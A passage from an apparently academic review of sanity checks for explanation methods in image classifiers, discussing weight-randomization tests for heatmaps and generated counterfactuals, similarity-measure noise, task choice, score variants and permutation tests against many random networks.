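With partial randomization, the objection is probably as serious for generated images as for heatmaps. If only the top layers are random, the remaining layers still respond to fur, spots and beaks, and a generator could turn a random mixture of these responses into a realistic animal. A researcher can allow for this by measuring how much the classifier has changed, for example by running the partly randomized classifier on the counterfactuals made for the trained one. If it still assigns most of them to the target class,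 they remain valid counterfactuals for it, and a method should not fail the test for producing them again.

Binder and colleagues suggest two similar corrections for heatmaps: comparing only the pixels to which the network responds, and leaving out the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. They acknowledge that these are hard to define formally or depend on the architecture, so the test would lose much of its generality. They also ask what we can learn about a well-trained network from a random one, since nobody would deploy the random one. This seems less of a problem, because the random network serves as a control for the explanation method, like a placebo in a drug trial, and so doesn't need to be worth deploying.

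### Noise that looks like sensitivity

Binder and colleagues' other main objection concerns the similarity measures. SSIM, which Adebayo and colleagues used to compare heatmaps, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the same patch in the two heatmaps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the covariance cannot be negative, this factor is smallest when the covariance is zero. Two patches of unrelated static achieve this without containing any information about the classifier. The same holds for rank correlation and for a normalized squared error. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, gradients and integrated gradients had squared errors close to 2, the value expected from unrelated maps with a mean of zero. They suspect that noise is partly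 responsible for these methods' good results.

Noise that varies between runs can make a method look sensitive to the classifier when it isn't. Suppose a method produces the same underlying map for a trained and a random classifier, but each run adds fresh noise with four times the variance of the map. The correlation between the two results is then $1/(1+4) = 0.2$, which looks like strong sensitivity to the classifier. Two runs with the trained classifier would also have a correlation of 0.2, so repeating the explanation without changing the classifier shows that noise explains the low correlation. Lin and colleagues included such a control in their tests of removal-based heatmaps.

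Repeating an explanation on the same input does not reveal noise from the classifier's own gradients. In a deep network, the gradient can vary erratically from one input to the next, but it is fixed for any given input. A plain gradient map is therefore perfectly repeatable but may still be mostly noise.

Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's parameters should change its explanations. But they conclude that the similarity score should be used only to check whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. This is a sensible rule, and it applies to the chest X-ray study by Cohen and colleagues. Their method's heatmaps changed faster under randomization than plain gradient maps did, which is good evidence that the classifier affected the heatmaps, but not that they were more faithful than the gradient maps.

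Generators usually don't produce pixel noise, so generated images benefit from it less in this test than raw gradient maps do, and comparing the two by similarity puts the generator at a disadvantage. But a diffusion model turns its random seed into realistic variation, such as a different pattern of fur. Fixing the seed within each pair removes most of this variation, and is easier than removing noise from gradients.

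### The choice of task

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld argue that some methods fail the randomization test because of the images it uses. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct heatmap for a trained network marks the digit, and a heatmap for a random network may mark it too. The two maps then agree even if the explanation method works properly.

They express this with a causal diagram in which the task, meaning the images together with their labels, influences both the trained network and the image under test. For a task $t$, let $M_t$ be the network trained on it, $M'$ a random network, and $S(x; M)$ the heatmap for image $x$. The effect of training on the heatmap is then

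$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big) \Pr(T = t \mid X = x).$$

Adebayo and colleagues in effect used one ordinary task for each image. Yona and Greenfeld's formula averages over every task in which that image could occur, including artificial ones. They designed three sets of tasks for which they knew roughly what a correct heatmap should show:

- They deleted the bottom half of about half the MNIST images and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones.
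- They added a rectangle or an empty circle to some digits, then trained one network to recognize the added shape and another to recognize the digit. Both reached an accuracy of 99 per cent.
- They placed two small ImageNet photographs together, one from a group that included espresso and bananas and the other from a group that included baboons and payphones. The label depended only on the photograph from the first group. A ResNet-18 learned this with an accuracy of about 77 per cent.

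Guided backpropagation, which fails the original test, gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks on all of these tasks. For a picture with an espresso in one half and a baboon in the other, the map for the network trained on the task marked only the espresso. The maps for a random ResNet-18 and for one trained on ordinary ImageNet marked both halves.

The experiment with added shapes is the most convincing because it compares two trained networks on the same images. Guided backpropagation marked the shape for one and the digit for the other, so it can show something about what a network has learned. But the evidence is example pictures without similarity scores, and it covers only guided backpropagation and plain gradients. The result also does not make guided backpropagation safe for ordinary photographs, where a user would still get much the same picture from a random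 network.

The formula makes the test easier to pass, because one task on which the heatmap changes is enough to give a nonzero result unless the differences happen to cancel. Yona and Greenfeld similarly note that the corrected test may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods. According to Binder and colleagues, Kokhlikyan and others (2021) also found that the same method can perform very differently when the network and the task change.

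Nobody seems to have tested this objection on generated images, but it probably applies to them too. If a photograph shows one cheetah in front of plain grass, a trained and a random classifier may both lead to changes in the cheetah because the generator can vary a cheetah more than it can vary grass. Placing two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, would separate the classifier's effect from the generator's. A faithful counterfactual for the trained network would turn the espresso into a banana, for example, and leave the baboon alone, while nothing in a random network would favor changing either half. The generator would have to be trained on such pairs first, or it might fail to keep two unrelated pictures side by side.

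### Faults in the explanation and faults in the classifier

A poor result can come from a bad explanation or a bad classifier, and it may be hard to tell which. In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, Akhavan Rahnama (2023) argues that this ambiguity affects every common evaluation, including model randomization, except comparison with simple models whose true importance values are known. In one example, LIME correctly gives high importance to the body of a bird, but the classifier still predicts a bird after the researcher removes those pixels. The usual evaluation would count this against LIME, although the classifier may have made a mistake on a strange image. *Unifying VXAI* describes a similar problem with judging heatmaps by eye, since a faulty method applied to a flawed classifier can produce a plausible map.

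The bird example is not clear-cut, because an explanation is supposed to describe the actual classifier, including its mistakes. If the classifier recognizes a bird without its body, a map that marks the body as essential may be wrong about that classifier. The better defence of LIME is that the altered photograph is unlike anything the classifier was trained on, so the prediction for it may have little to do with the prediction for the original.

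Full randomization removes part of the ambiguity, because the researcher knows that the network has learned nothing. If a method still shows recognizable spots on a leopard, something other than the target classifier's training produced them. With heatmaps, the remaining question is how much the architecture contributes. With generated images, the spots might also come from the generator, a helper classifier, a class label or the original photograph. The test doesn't show which component produced them, but researchers can find out by removing the components one at a time. For example, when Väth and colleagues switched off the cone projection, nearly all the class content disappeared from the random network's images.

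### Signs, scaling and the order of layers

Some failures disappear when the researcher prepares the maps differently. Integrated gradients, for example, fails when the signs are discarded but passes when they are kept. Binder and colleagues cite a 2018 note in which Sundararajan and Taly stress that researchers should compare signed values. The sign matters because it shows whether a pixel supports a class or counts against it.

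The way the maps are scaled also affects the measured distances. Adebayo and colleagues divided each map by its largest absolute value. This is reasonable for display because it keeps the colours in range, but it is a poor choice for measuring distances because one extreme pixel can change the scale of the whole map. Binder and colleagues divide by the root mean square of all the pixels instead, which is much more stable.

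Even the order of randomization can change the result. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shuffles the weights of a network in three ways: from the top down, from the bottom up, and one layer at a time. For four layers, the rank correlations with the original map were:

| Order of shuffling | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top down | 0.09 | 0.28 | −0.10 | 0.02 |
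| Bottom up | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.22 | −0.18 |
| One layer at a time | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.92 |

Shuffling only the fourth layer left the map almost unchanged. The method may be insensitive to this layer, or the layer may have little effect on the network's output for this image. Measuring how much the output changed would help distinguish these possibilities. A user who saw only the top-down scores would miss this ambiguity.

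For generated images, the equivalent of a sign is the direction of a change. In the two-dimensional example of a narrow learned prior, the signed similarities were mostly near 1 or −1, but their average was zero. Reporting the signed similarity for each random network is therefore better than reporting a single average.

### Two repaired versions of the test

In its usual form, the weight randomization test gives an average correlation over layers. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide to evaluating explanations in climate science, defines the score in this way. In symbols, with $\Phi(x, f)$ for the explanation of classifier $f$ on input $x$, $f_l$ for the classifier after randomizing layer $l$, and $\rho$ for the Spearman rank correlation,

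$$q = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \rho\big( \Phi(x, f),\, \Phi(x, f_l) \big).$$

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two changes. The smooth version of the test deals with noisy explanations. It replaces each explanation with an average over $N$ slightly noisy copies of the input,

$$\bar\Phi(x, f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Phi(x + \eta_i, f),$$

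where $\eta_i$ is random noise, and then compares the averages. In the earlier calculation, averaging 25 runs with independent noise would raise the correlation from 0.2 to $1/(1 + 4/25) \approx 0.86$, and it would become obvious that the underlying map had not changed.

Averaging gradients over noisy inputs gives a different explanation method, so someone who tests smoothed gradients and then uses plain ones has not tested the method they use.

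The efficient version avoids similarity measures. It randomizes the whole network once and asks how much more complex the explanation becomes. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, gives the formula as

$$\Psi = \frac{\xi\big(\Phi(x, f_R)\big) - \xi\big(\Phi(x, f)\big)}{\xi\big(\Phi(x, f)\big)},$$

where $f_R$ is the fully randomized classifier and $\xi$ measures complexity. The idea is that a trained network's heatmap should concentrate on a few regions, while a random network's should be disordered.

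Suppose a heatmap has 16 regions, and we measure its complexity by the entropy of its values, which is high when many different values are equally common. The trained network's map has four regions with the value 1 and twelve with the value 0, so its entropy is about 0.81 bits. Three random networks could then give quite different scores:

| Map for the random network | Entropy | Score $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|
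| Four different values, each in four regions | 2 bits | 1.47 |
| Four other regions marked with 1, the rest 0 | 0.81 bits | 0 |
| The same value everywhere | 0 bits | −1 |

The second map has changed completely but gets a score of zero. The third gets the worst possible score, although a blank map may be the right one for such a network.

Hedström and colleagues first presented both versions in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), where they report that the new scores are more reliable than the original ones. The added reliability is useful, but a reliable score can still measure the wrong property. The table also suggests that the efficient version should not be the only test.

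Comparing the complexity of explanations would be particularly unsuitable for generated images. A generator is meant to keep images orderly, so a picture guided by a random network may be no more complex than one guided by a trained network, even if the two show different animals. Inpainted heatmaps have the opposite problem, because they can become blank for a random network, as they did in the ostrich test by Yi and colleagues. The smooth version of the test is easier to adapt. One could repeat the explanation with many seeds rather than add noise to the input, then subtract the unguided baseline from each image and average the remaining changes. Averaging the images themselves would mostly produce a blur.

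### Comparing with many random networks

Recent work treats the random network more as a baseline for a method's results than as a test the method passes or fails. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner. Standard analyses of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The paper argues that explanations of neural networks need similar controls, and proposes a statistical test.

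The researcher first chooses a number $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits its network. The next step is to compute it for the trained network, giving $T_{\text{obs}}$, and for $B$ random networks, giving $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1},$$

where $\#$ counts the random networks that do at least as well as the trained one. The smallest possible value is $1/(B+1)$, so a researcher needs at least 20 random networks to get below 0.05 (or 19 to reach it exactly).

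The paper tries this on BERT, a language model, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative much better than guessing. But they were indistinguishable, in every layer, from probes trained on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, since much of it is already available in the word representations that enter the network.

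The same test could be useful for generated images because it compares scores and needs no measure of similarity between pictures. The diffusion study by Väth and colleagues used only one random network, so $B = 1$ and the test's p-value could not be lower than 0.5, however many images they made with that network. Twenty random networks with 300 images each would need 6,000 counterfactuals, a small number compared with the 92,400 images the study produced.

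What the test measures depends on the choice of $T$. If $T$ were the share of images that flip the target classifier's decision, a trained AlexNet without the cone projection would easily score higher than a random one, even though most of its images are adversarial and do not show the target class. The share that oracle classifiers recognize is better because it requires visible class content. A low p-value would then show that training the target classifier increases this content, but not that all of it reflects what the classifier learned.

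*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists alternatives to full randomization, including partly trained networks, shuffled labels, and random rotations of one layer's activations. A rotation preserves the layer's information and the overall size of its activations, but scrambles what the next layer receives. This might suit generator-guided explanations, where weak gradients from a fully random network could explain why its explanations differ from the trained network's. The paper warns that different baselines address different questions, and it calls removing such false discoveries "a low bar". Its larger concern is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, and comparisons with random networks cannot show which one is right, however many are used.

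*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which concerns reading concepts from a model's neurons, uses baseline checks much as Binder and colleagues recommend. A reading should be interpreted only if it passes two checks for results that arithmetic or sampling could produce by themselves. Seven further checks have no pass mark and describe the limits within which the reading is usable. The baselines are not random networks, but the same approach would work for generated images. We could use a randomization test to decide whether to look at the explanations at all, and other measurements to describe how far to trust them.

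### Three reasons for similar images

If a method produces similar images for a trained and a random classifier, it may be ignoring the classifier. Alternatively, the classifier may steer the method while the learned prior limits how much the images can visibly differ, or the images may differ in a way that the similarity measure does not detect. These possibilities need different remedies, and the similarity score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

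The easiest check is to fix every seed and subtract one image from the other. If a method does not use the classifier, the difference should be zero, apart from small rounding errors that also appear between two runs of the same classifier. This is why the digits had to be identical when Shih and colleagues trained the GAN in GANMEX without the target classifier. Any larger difference shows that the classifier had some influence, though perhaps too little for a user to notice.

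Three further controls help with the remaining cases. The first is the unguided baseline, with all other components still running. The second repeats the comparison with another generator, ideally one that can vary the image in more ways. The third uses a planted feature and a detector trained to find it. For example, the researcher could teach the classifier to associate forks with cicadas, then use a fork detector. The table shows the expected result in each case.

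| Reason for the similarity | Unguided baseline | Second generator | Planted feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method ignores the classifier | Both images match it | Both images change, but still match each other | Does not appear with either generator |
| The prior leaves little room | Both images stay close to it or move along the same few directions | The images differ more if the new generator is less restrictive | Appears only if the generator can draw it |
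| The measure misses the difference | The images depart from it in different ways, which the score does not register | The score may stay high with both | The detector finds it although the score stays high |

The planted feature is the most direct way to detect a bad similarity measure. A fork in a 30 by 30 pixel patch covers less than 2 per cent of a standard 224 by 224 ImageNet image, so a score averaged over the image will hardly change even if the whole patch does. The researcher should compare the network before and after planting the fork, because a generator might draw forks anyway.

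Results from a second generator are harder to interpret. Two generators trained on the same photographs may share a prior, so agreement between them does not prove that the content comes from the classifier. If the new generator is worse, its mistakes may also make the images differ. Including several generators trained on different data would help, as would varying one setting of the same generator, such as the number of codes in an autoencoder or the amount of noise that a diffusion method adds to the photograph.

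People can also judge by eye how similar two explanations are, but they can miss differences that a numerical score captures. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that this happened in the original experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, where heatmaps from before and after randomization looked very similar but some scores distinguished them. The network therefore influenced those heatmaps, but the difference does not help someone who can only look at them. An explanation made for people should change visibly when the classifier has learned something different. A numerical change may be enough for an automated audit, which could compute the difference and use it.
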